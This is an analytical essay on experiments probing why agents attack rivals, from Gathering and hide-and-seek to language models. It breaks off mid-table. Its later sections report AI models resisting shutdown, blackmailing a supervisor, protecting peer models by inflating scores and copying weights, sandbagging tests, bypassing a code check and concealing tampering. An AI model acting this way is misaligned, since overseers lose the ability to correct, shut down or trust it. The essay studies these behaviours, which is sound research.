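The two-gatherer example simplifies Gathering, a game in which Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents, which learned to shoot each other over apples. In later studies, agents learned to barricade themselves against opponents, and language models attacked one another or wrote programs that attacked each other. How much each study shows about the agents' reasons depends on the tests the researchers ran.

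### When gatherers learn to shoot

In Gathering, two players move around a small grid for 1,000 time steps. Each player sees a colour image of the squares up to 15 ahead of it and 10 to either side. It chooses among eight actions: moving in one of four directions, turning left or right, firing a beam, and standing still. The beam travels in a straight line and removes a rival after two hits. Only apples earn any reward, and they grow back after a delay.

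Each player had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in the image and outputs a value for each of the eight actions. The network was small, with two hidden layers of 32 units. It learned from steps drawn at random from a store of recent play, and random exploration fell from 100% to 10% of steps.

Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a tagged player stayed out. After 40 million training steps, they divided each agent's shots by the time both players were in the game. Agents fired more often where apples were scarcer or removals were longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When the firing rate changed later, it almost always rose.

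Agents with a higher discount factor, which gives more weight to later rewards, also fired more. But when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even the agents with the highest discount factor did not learn to shoot.

All of this fits the idea that training selected shooting because it frees apples. The shooter loses out immediately and gains only while the rival is absent, so shooting should become more common as the absence gets longer and as later apples count for more. It should disappear when the rival's absence brings no extra apples. If the shooting were just noise, its rate would be the same under all these conditions.

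The scarcity result is the weakest part of this evidence. When apples grow back slowly, an agent spends much of its time waiting, so it loses almost nothing by wasting a shot. Useless firing could therefore persist in scarce games and disappear in plentiful ones. The removal-time result is harder to explain that way, because a longer removal does not reduce what an agent loses by wasting a shot while both players are present. But a longer removal gives the shooter more time alone with the apples and also increases its loss if the rival shoots first, so some of the extra shooting may be defensive.

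### Greed and fear

Leibo and colleagues' payoff analysis helps to separate these two motives. They took policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and policies trained with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. They then matched the policies against each other and averaged the returns to get four numbers: R for two cooperators, P for two defectors, T for a defector facing a cooperator, and S for that cooperator. The game is a social dilemma if

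R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S

and at least one of two further conditions holds. Greed means T > R, so that attacking a peaceful player pays. Fear means P > S, so that fighting back pays. Most of the Gathering games that met the definition were prisoner's dilemmas, in which both hold.

The two-gatherer example gives a feel for the numbers. Suppose an aggressive player shoots its rival each time the rival returns from a 25-step absence, and two aggressive players take turns at shooting first. The average number of apples per step is then:

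| Player and opponent | Scarce apples | Plentiful apples |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful against peaceful (R) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Aggressive against peaceful (T) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Peaceful against aggressive (S) | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Aggressive against aggressive (P) | 0.49 | 0.50 |

When apples are scarce, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When they are plentiful, T falls below R, so an agent no longer has a reason to shoot a peaceful rival (greed). But it still has a reason to shoot an aggressive one (fear), however many apples there are.

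In the real game, T > R is the more useful finding, because when the opponent rarely shoots, safety can explain little of what an aggressive policy gains. But the analysis compares whole policies, and policies trained in different games may also differ in how well they collect apples. One could check this by playing the same matches with the defectors' beams switched off.

Two other results suggest that the firing rate is not a reliable measure of motive. Larger networks fired more, which Leibo and colleagues think is because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking up apples. Agents that trained on a larger store of past play fired less, apparently because it improves dodging more than aiming. An agent that seldom fires may just have poor aim, or a rival that is good at dodging.

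### What the trained gatherer represents

The study compares only agents trained separately, in different games or with different settings. Kenton and colleagues call such changes pre-policy interventions. We can learn from them why training produced agents that shoot, but not what those agents compute once trained.

A Q-learner picks the action with the highest estimated value, so when it fires, its estimate for firing is higher than for the alternatives. But the estimate is a single number that doesn't show how the network computed it. The network could be combining the rival's position with the supply of apples, or it could be giving firing a high value whenever a red square (the rival's colour) is straight ahead. Either kind of network would fire more after training with scarce apples.

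The network probably doesn't explicitly forecast how long a rival will be gone. Its input is a single image and it has no memory, so once the rival vanishes it cannot distinguish a tagged rival from one that has wandered out of view, let alone predict how long the absence will last. Longer removals could still raise the average value of an image with no rival in it, and Q-learning would pass that value back to the shot. Leibo and colleagues don't claim more than this. They note that such algorithms are a leading theory of how animals learn habits, and say their model covers only the part of cooperation that arises by habit.

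In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) changed the reward instead of the game. They trained each agent on its own apples plus a weight *w* times the other's, with *w* set to 0 for selfish policies and 0.5 for cooperative ones. This makes a shot less valuable, because the shooter bears part of the rival's loss. In the two-gatherer example, the advantage of firing becomes 10.5 − 11.0*w*. At a weight of 0.5 that is still 5.0 apples, so the cooperative agents should have kept shooting, though the real game also requires aiming and a second hit, which reduce the advantage. The paper reports the agents' rewards but not their shots, so it is hard to know how far this training reduced shooting.

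### Shelters and ramps

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with boxes, ramps and walls. On each step, the hiders earned 1 if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 otherwise, and the seekers' reward was the reverse. Agents could push objects and lock them in place, but they earned no reward for doing so. During an opening phase, the seekers couldn't move and no agent earned any reward, so anything the hiders built then was strictly reward-neutral.

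The teams went through six phases, each a reply to the one before:

| Phase | Approximate episodes of training |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run | From the start |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to climb in | 100 million |
| Hiders move the ramps away and lock them first | 110 million |
| Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter | 380 million |
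| Hiders lock the boxes too before building | Later still |

Hiders could have locked ramps from the beginning, but they did so regularly only after seekers had started climbing them. As each team learned, it changed the effects of the other team's actions, much as an experimenter might, and the other team's behaviour changed in response. This order of events is good evidence that training selected ramp-locking because it kept seekers out.

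This is not evidence that a trained hider locks ramps because it expects a seeker to climb them. To test that, one could stop training a hider at the fourth phase and give it ramps that are plainly too low to reach the top of a wall. If it still locked them, even when that left too little time to finish its shelter, the locking would look more like a habit. Pairing the hider with seekers that never learned to climb would be a poor test, because it can't see what its opponents have learned while they are still immobile.

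Baker and colleagues tested whether what the agents had learned carried over to other tasks. They retrained hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks and compared them with agents trained from scratch and agents previously rewarded for exploring. The hide-and-seek agents did somewhat better at locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a set order, and arranging boxes to a blueprint. They had no advantage at counting objects or, more surprisingly, at building a shelter around an object. If the agents had a general idea of a shelter as a way to block access, one would expect it to help there. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents reused ways of perceiving the world more than skills. A skill can be hard to retrain for other reasons, so the shelter result is only mild evidence that the agents lacked this general idea.

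In hide-and-seek, agents mostly keep competitors out rather than remove them. They come closest to removal in a variant with food, where hiders learned to trap the seekers to protect the food.

### Programs written by language models

A language model may know from its training text that removing a rival leaves more for everyone else. It may also learn this from the prompt, or simply do what the prompt seems to invite. Interpreting each experiment with language models therefore requires checking how much of the motive the researchers wrote into the prompt.

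In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs to play two games, Gathering and Cleanup. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. All ten players ran the same program. After each round of play, the model received its program's average reward and revised the program to improve it. In one of the two conditions, it also received four social scores, for efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace.

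With reward alone, the printed Gathering program divides the map into strips and adds several levels of combat. It fires whenever a shot would remove a player, turns to line up such shots, and chases opponents that have already been hit. With the social scores, the printed program assigns each apple to the nearest player and never fires.

The combat code is odd because it doesn't serve the goal stated in the prompt, which was the highest reward per agent. Since every agent would run the same program, removing one shifts apples from one copy to another and wastes a few steps. This could raise the average reward only if the remaining players were better placed to collect the apples the removed player left.

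The prompt may explain the attacks in the code better than the apples do. It described the beam as a way to remove rivals for 25 steps, repeated that two hits were enough, and supplied ready-made functions for listing opponents, aiming at them and taking an "exploitative" action. A model trained on a lot of text about combat games might well use such tools. The peaceful program is weak evidence for a similar reason, because the social scores came with a definition of peace as the absence of aggressive beaming. The model was still instructed to maximise reward, but it had just been told that shooting lowers a score.

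Average apple collection in Gathering was almost the same in both conditions, at 3.47 and 3.53 apples per step for Claude's programs and 4.58 and 4.59 for Gemini's. The combat code therefore either rarely ran or barely reduced collection. Gallego doesn't report how many shots the programs fired.

One advantage of programs over networks is that anyone can read the conditions under which they act. In Cleanup, each use of the cleaning beam subtracts 1 from the agent's reward and brings no immediate gain. One program written with the social scores sends out more cleaners as the river gets dirtier, so its cleaning depends on the state of the river. The printed combat code checks whether a rival is within reach and how many hits it has taken, but not whether apples are scarce. Within that program, removing rivals is therefore an end in itself, whatever led the model to write it. One could run the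 missing test on the model itself by changing the prompt so that the beam only flashes and checking whether the model still writes combat code.

In a separate experiment, Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 for programs that exploit flaws in the game. One of its attacks on Cleanup permanently disabled the other nine players by overwriting their timers, which raised the attacker's reward from 17 to 103. The attacker benefited from removing the others because only one player ran the attack, but Claude wrote it largely because it had been asked to cheat.

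### Language models as players

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026, *OpenSocialJax*) had current models, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, play the games directly. In their orchard game, OpenHarvest, five agents eat apples for five trials of up to 400 steps. An eaten apple grows back only if there are other apples nearby, so a patch never recovers once all its apples are eaten.

Each agent can also "zap" another, which sends the victim back to a starting point and freezes it for 12 steps. According to the prompt, only the agent's own points count, a zap gives nobody points, and the victim loses the 12 steps and the walk back. The prompt does not mention that this leaves more apples for the shooter. This is about as close to the original Gathering as a prompt can get while still explaining the rules, although it mildly suggests zapping by listing it among the things an agent might be working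 on. Unfortunately, the main results cover points, cleaning and how long the orchard lasts, but not the number of zaps.

Leaving an apple on the tree is another action that earns no direct reward. Claude Opus 5.5 waited for apples to grow back when it played with copies of itself, and its orchards lasted much longer than other models' did. When it shared the orchard with four other models that stripped the trees, it stopped waiting for regrowth. One of its notes reads, "Apples held back mostly go to others". It still picked apples at their most valuable stage, so it hadn't simply become careless.

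This resembles contingency degradation, because the other players broke the link between waiting and eating later. The change fits the view that Claude waited in order to get apples later. However, the result comes from only three generated maps, and everything about the other players changed at once. The notes are the model's own account and could be wrong. Even when playing with its own copies, Claude showed less restraint from the third trial on.

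The opposite happened with river cleaning in the companion game, OpenCleanup. Claude kept cleaning when two of the other models almost stopped, even though its score fell far below what it earned when playing with copies of itself. Cleaning still made apples grow, and Claude ate some of them, so its persistence isn't evidence against self-interest. A better test would be whether Claude keeps cleaning when the river no longer affects the apples.

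### Attacks under scarcity

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a simulation based on Sugarscape, a classic model of creatures competing for food on a grid. Agents spend energy to move and die when it runs out. In one experiment, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash in 50%. The other five models never attacked.

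The prompt didn't instruct agents to survive, but it did say that they could "attack and kill other agents in your local view to get their energy", and that an agent without energy dies. With no food on the grid, killing a rival doesn't leave more food for the attacker, which gains only the energy it takes from the victim. If we treat energy as the reward, the attack earns a direct reward, and the experiment is about robbery rather than removing a competitor.

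Adding a sentence that told the agent it was a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's drop may reflect genuine survival instincts rather than strategic play. That seems a stretch, because the added sentence didn't change what an attack does. The drop shows that the attacks depend on how the model reads the situation, which an association with survival stories would also predict. All the attack rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, chance alone would produce a difference as large as GPT-4o's about 8% of the time.

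The two-agent experiment also does not show that scarcity caused the attacks, because it has no matching condition with food. Some models attacked in the larger simulations, where food was available, but those simulations differed in many other ways. A modified experiment could test whether agents attack to remove competitors by putting a little food on the grid and having attacks destroy the victim's energy instead of transferring it.

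*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) varied scarcity in a controlled way, though for a different offence. Four copies of a model had to survive 13 turns and could draw power from a shared battery or from a forbidden grid that supplied hospitals and homes. The prompt set survival as the goal and spelled out the harm of using the grid. Nearly half of the 11 models used the grid substantially more often when power was scarce. But some also used it when they already had enough power to last the whole game, up to 36 times in a single simulation. For those models, the need to survive can't be the whole explanation. None of the models could remove a rival, so the study is useful here mainly as an example of how a condition without need can test a motive that looks obvious.

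### Which tests the researchers ran

| Study | Changed scarcity | Changed removal time | Blocked effect | Value readout | Internal edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues, Gathering | Yes, in training | Yes, in training | No | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues, Gathering with shared reward | No | No | No | No | No |
| Baker and colleagues, hide-and-seek | Does not apply | Does not apply | Only by opponents, in training | No | No |
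| Gallego, written programs | No | No | No | No, but the code is readable | No |
| Guo and colleagues, OpenHarvest | Not separately | No | For waiting, by other players; not for zaps | No | No |
| Masumori and Ikegami, attacks | Only between different experiments | No, death is permanent | No | No | No |

Researchers have changed the environments that agents train in, but they haven't taken a trained agent that removes competitors and changed the effect of removing them.

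### An experiment that would settle Gathering

Gathering is the natural game for this test because its networks are tiny and its rules are simple. The main difficulty is that a frozen network can respond to a change only if its inputs contain signs of it, and the network must learn what those signs mean before it is frozen, without practising the response being tested.

One solution is to add three coloured marks to the edge of the image, showing whether beams work, whether the rival eats apples, and whether the rival is armed. Training would include ordinary games, with all three set to yes, and games with other settings, in which the agent has no fire button. In the second kind, the agent can learn that it needn't dodge a harmless beam or race a rival that doesn't eat. It can't learn a simple rule such as "hold fire when the mark is red", because it can't fire in those games. Similarly,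 the rats in the devaluation experiments learned about the spoiled food away from the lever, so that they couldn't simply learn not to press it.

The experimenter then freezes the network, turns off exploration, gives the fire button back and runs four new conditions:

| Why the agent fires | Beams harmless | Rival eats nothing, unarmed | Rival eats nothing, armed | Rival eats, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
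| To free apples | Stops | Stops | Stops | Continues |
| For safety | Stops | Stops | Continues | Stops |
| Removal has become an end | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Habit, misplaced credit or association | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |

An agent that fires both for apples and for safety would stop only in the first two conditions. If an agent keeps firing in every condition, the experimenter should check that it has learned what the marks mean. An agent that stops dodging harmless beams but still fires its own has learned that the beams are harmless but isn't using that to decide whether to shoot. A fourth, meaningless mark would also help, in case any unfamiliar combination of colours makes the agent fire less. Because differences in firing rates emerge early in training and then persist, the experiment needs many separately trained agents, not many games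 with one.

Next, the experimenter deletes the rival from the image and records how much the agent's value estimate rises. In a Q-network, this estimate is the highest of the eight action values, and in an actor–critic agent it comes from the critic. The test requires one change to the original game, a visible countdown after each removal, so that a removed rival doesn't look the same as one out of view.

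Deleting the rival doesn't show why the agent shoots, because any agent that aims will stop shooting when its target disappears. An internal edit that erases the rival has the same problem. The edit should leave the rival in place and change only what the network represents about the rival's behaviour, for example by pushing the activations along a direction that represents "this rival eats nothing".

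| Why the agent fires | Value gain from deleting an ordinary rival | Value gain from deleting an unarmed rival that eats nothing | Shots after the edit to "eats nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| To free apples | Positive | None | Fewer |
| For safety | Positive | None | No change |
| Removal has become an end | Positive | Positive in a Q-network | No change |
| Habit, misplaced credit or association | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | No change |

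The habit explanation makes no firm prediction about value, because a network can correctly estimate the value of the rival's absence and still fire in response to a cue. Three of the four explanations predict no change after the edit, so a failed edit would prove little unless it also changed something else, such as how hard the agent races the rival to an apple.

### The nearest precedents

No published study seems to have run any of these tests on a trained Gathering agent. The closest work edits agents' representations in other games.

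*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes agents that predict a set of named concepts and act on them. They play a team game in which tagging opponents is part of how a team wins. Forcing the concept "Range" to 1 made the agents far more likely to tag. Range presumably records whether an opponent is close enough to tag. If so, the edit shows that tagging depends on whether the agent represents an opponent as within reach, but it doesn't show whether tagging also depends on what the tag would achieve.

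*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) comes closer to editing the representation of a rival. In a social dilemma with a polluted resource, changing agent 1's internal estimate of agent 4 made agent 1 collide with agent 2. Further edits revealed no direct link between agents 1 and 2, although the collision had suggested that they were keeping track of each other. Agent 1 was responding to agent 4 and to the pollution, and it normally avoided agent 2 only because both had settled into fixed patterns of movement.

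A gatherer's shots could mislead an observer in the same way. In one frame published by Leibo and colleagues, the blue player points its beam at the spot where apples grow back while the red player approaches from the south. A player that had only learned to fire at that spot would still hit many rivals, because rivals go where the apples are, but editing its representation of the rival would not change its shots.

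## Language-model agents that resisted shutdown

Unlike a gatherer's network, many language models write out their reasoning before they act. This text, called the chain of thought, often includes the later effect that an action is meant to achieve. The stated effect may not be the real reason for the action, and researchers have argued about this most over models that blocked their own shutdown.

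### Maths problems and a shutdown script

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. As Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, each model had to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, the model learned that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

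Disabling the script solves no maths problem, so it earns no direct reward. It can help with the task only by keeping the model running long enough to get the remaining problems.

OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88–95% of trials. When the user's message told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the message added that it should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with the task, and in 2% when the message also said that this instruction took priority over all others.

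Some models resisted shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. Models obeyed this instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

The wording clearly has a large effect, but these results provide little evidence about motive. An instruction to allow shutdown could lead the model to comply whether it would otherwise have resisted in order to finish the problems or to keep running.

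### The reply from Google DeepMind

Schlatter and colleagues' organisation, Palisade Research, had released early results in 2025. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times per condition. The team used a stricter measure. It counted a model as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem straight away, so a model that first saved its answers counted as non-compliant.

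| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and told it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Asked to shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

The models o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run of the last three conditions, with 500 runs each.

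The team read Gemini's reasoning from the runs where it failed to comply despite the advance instruction. Each time, the model wrote that it needed to complete its task or save its progress. In 89% of these runs, its reasoning also mentioned the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The team concluded that the model was confused about which instruction took priority, and that the environment gave little evidence of a drive to survive.

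The last row of the table is the best evidence that the models resisted shutdown in order to finish the maths. Once the answers are in, staying on can no longer help, so a model that resisted only to finish should stop resisting, and all three did. This is close to the formal test of intention. A model that wanted to stay on as an end in itself would still have had a reason to resist, though it might have complied if that wish was weaker than its tendency to follow instructions. The team accepts that a mild preference of this kind is possible.

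The other two rows with full compliance are harder to interpret. The clarified prompt gave shutdown priority and also told the model to keep running the command. The strict measure counted a model as failing if it stopped and waited to be switched off, so the second instruction may account for some of the rise from 84% to 100%. The team tested the threat of being wiped only with the clarified prompt, where compliance was already 100%. Adding the threat to the prompt that produced 84% would make a weak tendency toward self-preservation easier to detect, since that rate had room to fall.

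### Narrow and general motives

One answer to the DeepMind team is that clearer instructions don't always work. Grok 4, which the team didn't test, still resisted in two thirds of trials after Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade clarified their instructions. When the DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, they worked less well than the team's own. So some of the disagreement is about exact wording, which is a little worrying, since an ordinary user won't test several versions of an instruction.

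The other answer is that the team's account of the reasoning is correct but matters less than the team suggests. A model that blocks shutdown to finish some maths problems is still blocking shutdown as a means to an end. Theorists have long predicted this behaviour, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps running. They call intermediate aims that serve almost any goal convergent instrumental goals.

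In the discussion that followed, a member of the DeepMind team distinguished two forms of the motive. In the narrow form, the model blocks shutdown because shutdown would prevent it from finishing its current task. In the general form, training has left the model with a tendency to preserve itself whenever it can, whatever the task. The team's results fit the narrow form but don't rule out the general one.

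A critic replied that the theory needs only the narrow form. A model could work out afresh in each session that staying on is useful, and it would then resist shutdown across many tasks without any lasting wish to survive. The main question was whether people can control the goal in each session. If a sentence in the prompt reliably puts shutdown first, a narrow motive is manageable. The critic expected each such sentence to fix only one behaviour, while the same reasoning could still produce others.

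Thorstad adds that an agent usually has several goals. Staying on may help with one goal but conflict with another, such as doing what people want, so the agent won't necessarily resist shutdown. He also points out that Schlatter and colleagues studied a single harmless task, and that most of the resistance that persisted under clearer instructions came from one model. These are good reasons not to predict catastrophe from the experiment, but they don't count against the narrow explanation of why the models disabled the script.

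A blackmail experiment comes closer to the general form. Anthropic's model Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In another version, Anthropic gave the models no goal and told them that their replacement had the same priorities, yet most still used blackmail.

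If the models had believed this, shutdown would not have threatened any goal that the replacement shared. But some wrote that they couldn't verify the claim, while others wrote that self-preservation was critical. The prompt also told models to consider what the situation implied for their ability to keep pursuing their goals. Hopman and colleagues removed that instruction, and blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%. (Later models do much better on the original tests, as Anthropic has reported.)

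### Do the stakes matter?

If a model does harm to protect a task, we would expect it to do so more readily when the task is more important. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested this with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They paired a range of goals with a range of harms and gave the model two options: commit the harm and keep the goal, or refuse and lose it. They compared the model's logits, or scores, for the two answers.

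In separate questions, the model judged which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe. The researchers turned these judgments into a scale of importance and a scale of severity, and used them to predict the first set of choices:

preference for harm ≈ a + b × importance − c × severity

This simple sum explained more than half of the variation in choices held out from the fit. The importance of the goal therefore affected the model's choices, as we would expect if the harm is a means of keeping the goal. However, the result concerns one model choosing between two stated options, and a model that has to find its own options may behave differently.

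Jaipersaud and Creager tested that as well, by spreading the facts across a mailbox that the model had to search. They split the rate of harmful action into two factors:

P(harm) = P(reaches a decision) × P(harm, given a decision)

A 5% rate of harmful actions could mean that the model always faces the choice and nearly always refuses, or that it reaches the choice in one run out of ten and then chooses the harmful action half the time. In the agentic tests, low rates came mostly from runs that never reached a decision, so they were weak evidence that the model would refuse.

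A model that takes a harmful action as a means to an end should also take it less often when it wouldn't work. *Propensity Inference* (2026) varied whether an unsanctioned action would be effective and found that this made little difference to how often models took it. That is some evidence that vivid features of the story influenced the models more than consequences did. The paper cautions that the models may not have believed what the edits to the scenario implied, and that these edits were subtler than those involving threats or conflicting goals, which often ran to several paragraphs.

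### Protecting another model

The narrow motive of finishing its task explains why a model would keep itself running, but not why it would keep a different model running when its task requires the opposite. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes a study from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz that tested whether seven models would do this. Each had to evaluate another model or manage the server that held that model's weights, and doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown.

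The instructions neither asked the models to prevent a peer's shutdown nor stressed the importance of any goal, but all seven models protected their peers to some degree, a behavior called peer preservation. Some raised a peer's scores above the threshold for shutdown, changed configuration files or copied the peer's weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials for a peer it had worked well with, and Gemini 3 Pro copied weights in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly and argued that its peer deserved an appeal.

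In other work, published in March 2026, Google DeepMind found that models' scheming to preserve themselves dropped to almost nothing once the researchers removed language that stressed the assigned goal. Such language doesn't explain the peer study's results, because that study didn't emphasize goals.

However, besides the prompt, each model read documents in the environment about its history with the other model, and it protected the other model much more strongly when that history was friendly. Loyalty would predict this difference, and so would continuing a story about two partners, but a general rule against deleting things would not. Dawn Song, who led the study, told Kahn that the team doesn't know why the models behave this way. Their possible explanations include role-play, patterns in training data, an overly broad idea of harm from safety training, and a genuine motive to preserve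 other models.

Some models also behaved better when they thought people were watching. *Extending performative misalignment* argues that this kind of gap has two possible explanations. A model may be protecting a goal from its overseers, or it may have recognised a safety test and be producing the behaviour it thinks the researchers are looking for. Both explanations predict similar actions and similar private reasoning.

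*How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes two broader criticisms that also apply to such demonstrations. First, researchers find these behaviours by searching for them, so it is unclear how often they occur in ordinary use. Second, alarming actions often have innocent explanations. The Berkeley and Santa Cruz team partly addressed the first criticism by running tests in software that companies use for real agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro often copied a peer's weights there too, though the scenario was still invented.

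A useful control would keep the friendly history but replace the peer with an ordinary program that faces deletion after a bad review. If models protected the program just as often, the friendly history would explain more of the behavior than any concern for other AI models.

### Investigating a single action

*Model Incrimination* sets out a general procedure for such cases, now called model forensics. Investigators first read the chain of thought to form hypotheses about why the model acted. They then change the environment in ways that should lead to different behavior depending on which hypothesis is right. Nobody has an independent record of a model's motives, so they look for several different experiments whose results agree.

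The paper applies the procedure to six environments. In one, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had to add an automatic check to a software library and save its changes. The check found many old errors and blocked the save. The model was supposed to fix the errors, but in 13% of runs it bypassed the check.

The model's reasoning often mentioned how much work the repairs would take. The rate of workarounds fell steadily as the investigators removed errors, as expected if effort was the reason. The model also never advised someone else in the same position to leave the errors alone, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood the instructions. Together, these results are good evidence that the model was avoiding effort.

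The investigators also tested whether the model knew its user would object. They let it choose how widely a reviewer would check its work, expecting a model with something to hide to prefer a narrow review. The model didn't choose the narrow review more often after using a workaround. This is weak evidence against concealment, but the model may have recognised the test, or not understood that a narrow review would protect it.

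### When the stated motive is not the main cause

In related work, Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's files revealed that its main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used its product to monitor an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model disclosed concerns instead of just editing the email. It never did so when the investigators replaced the surveillance material with something mundane.

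The researchers then had the model justify each change to the email. In separate experiments, they edited the files to weaken one possible motive at a time.

| Motive | Disclosures that cited it | Fall in disclosure after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting investors | 100% | 11 points |
| Obeying the law | 97% | 9 points |
| Ethics | 84% | 30 points |

The model cited ethics least often of the three motives, yet the ethical edit had by far the largest effect, so anyone relying on the model's justifications would have ranked its motives wrongly. But when asked to rank its motives, the model usually put human rights first, which matches the effects of the edits. A ranking is much more informative than a list of every reason that applies.

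The edits aren't a perfect measure either. The ethical edit changed the surveillance from people to vehicles, which probably also made the company a safer investment and its work more clearly lawful. Changing the recipient also changed how often the model disclosed its concerns, from 88% of emails to the board to 29% of those to a reporter and 11% of those to landlords. If the objection were purely ethical, the rate should not depend so much on who has money at stake.

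Some causes also had no clear effect when tested alone. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden at first lowered disclosure by only 6 points, which could be chance. After the investigators removed most of the other reasons, the same change lowered it from 19% to 3%. The definition of intention had the same problem in the example of Louis and his two victims.

### Confusion or a wish to be deployed

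The procedure can also lead investigators to clear a model too readily. In another of Singh and Kroiz's environments, a model took an arithmetic test after reading that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment and lead developers to erase its knowledge of arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 deliberately underperformed in 60.5% of runs and o3 in 31.6%. R1's reasoning showed that it often took the notice as an instruction to do badly. After the investigators made it clearer that the notice was not an instruction, the rates fell to 4.2% for R1 and zero for o3.

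Singh and Kroiz first wrote that confusion fully explained both models' behaviour. A researcher who had worked on an earlier, more detailed study of o3 objected and supplied data from that study, which had varied the consequence of a high score. o3 underperformed when the consequence was losing knowledge or not being deployed, but not when it was something unrelated. This was true even for many prompts without the sentence Singh and Kroiz thought had confused it.

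One of the investigators agreed that the new data answered that objection, and they had already conceded that their wording about o3 was too strong. The data give some evidence that o3 was avoiding those consequences, but not that this was its main reason. I think the method matters more here than the conclusion about o3. An edit that stops an action may have removed the motive for it, or may have added a stronger reason not to act. Changing only the consequence is a more direct test, and is essentially outcome devaluation.

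### Testing the reasoning itself

Investigators can also test whether particular sentences in the chain of thought affect the action. Singh and Kroiz gave R1 an evaluation and a note, supposedly from an earlier copy of R1, admitting that the copy had made the questions too easy in order to keep models out of autonomous weapons. R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs, but in only 7.4% when the note came from a human whistleblower.

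R1 often reasoned that it should be consistent with its earlier copy. When the investigators discarded each sentence it wrote about the copy and had it generate another, concealment fell to 33.0%. The sentences therefore had some influence, but most of the concealment remained without them.

Macar and colleagues found that models' sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on how often they resorted to blackmail, so such a sentence can state a motive that isn't driving the decision.

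Reasons given afterwards are even less reliable. In a guessing game, Kimi K2 Thinking sometimes opened a file that contained the answer. The model answered yes about 80% of the time when investigators asked whether its own action was legitimate, but never when they described the same action as someone else's.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

All these tests change the text that a model reads during the task, so the model may recognise that it is being tested and respond to that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) leaves the task alone and changes what the model believes beforehand, to find out whether it acts to please its grader. In one of the paper's examples, an o3 checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data indicated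 that a grader rewarded even ones.

To change a model's belief, the researchers train it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat a false claim as true. The documents might say that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. They describe what graders reward but never show a model acting on it, so the model being trained can't simply copy the behaviour.

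One such belief isn't enough. If the model starts to write comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers therefore train two copies with opposite beliefs. The first learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the second learns the reverse. The measure is

gap = (rate of comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate in the second)

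A positive gap means the model favors the grader over users. The researchers usually compare the rates on a log-odds scale, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further toward that limit.

Researchers applied the method to checkpoints of o3 from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use an editing tool it needed to finish its task.

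| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
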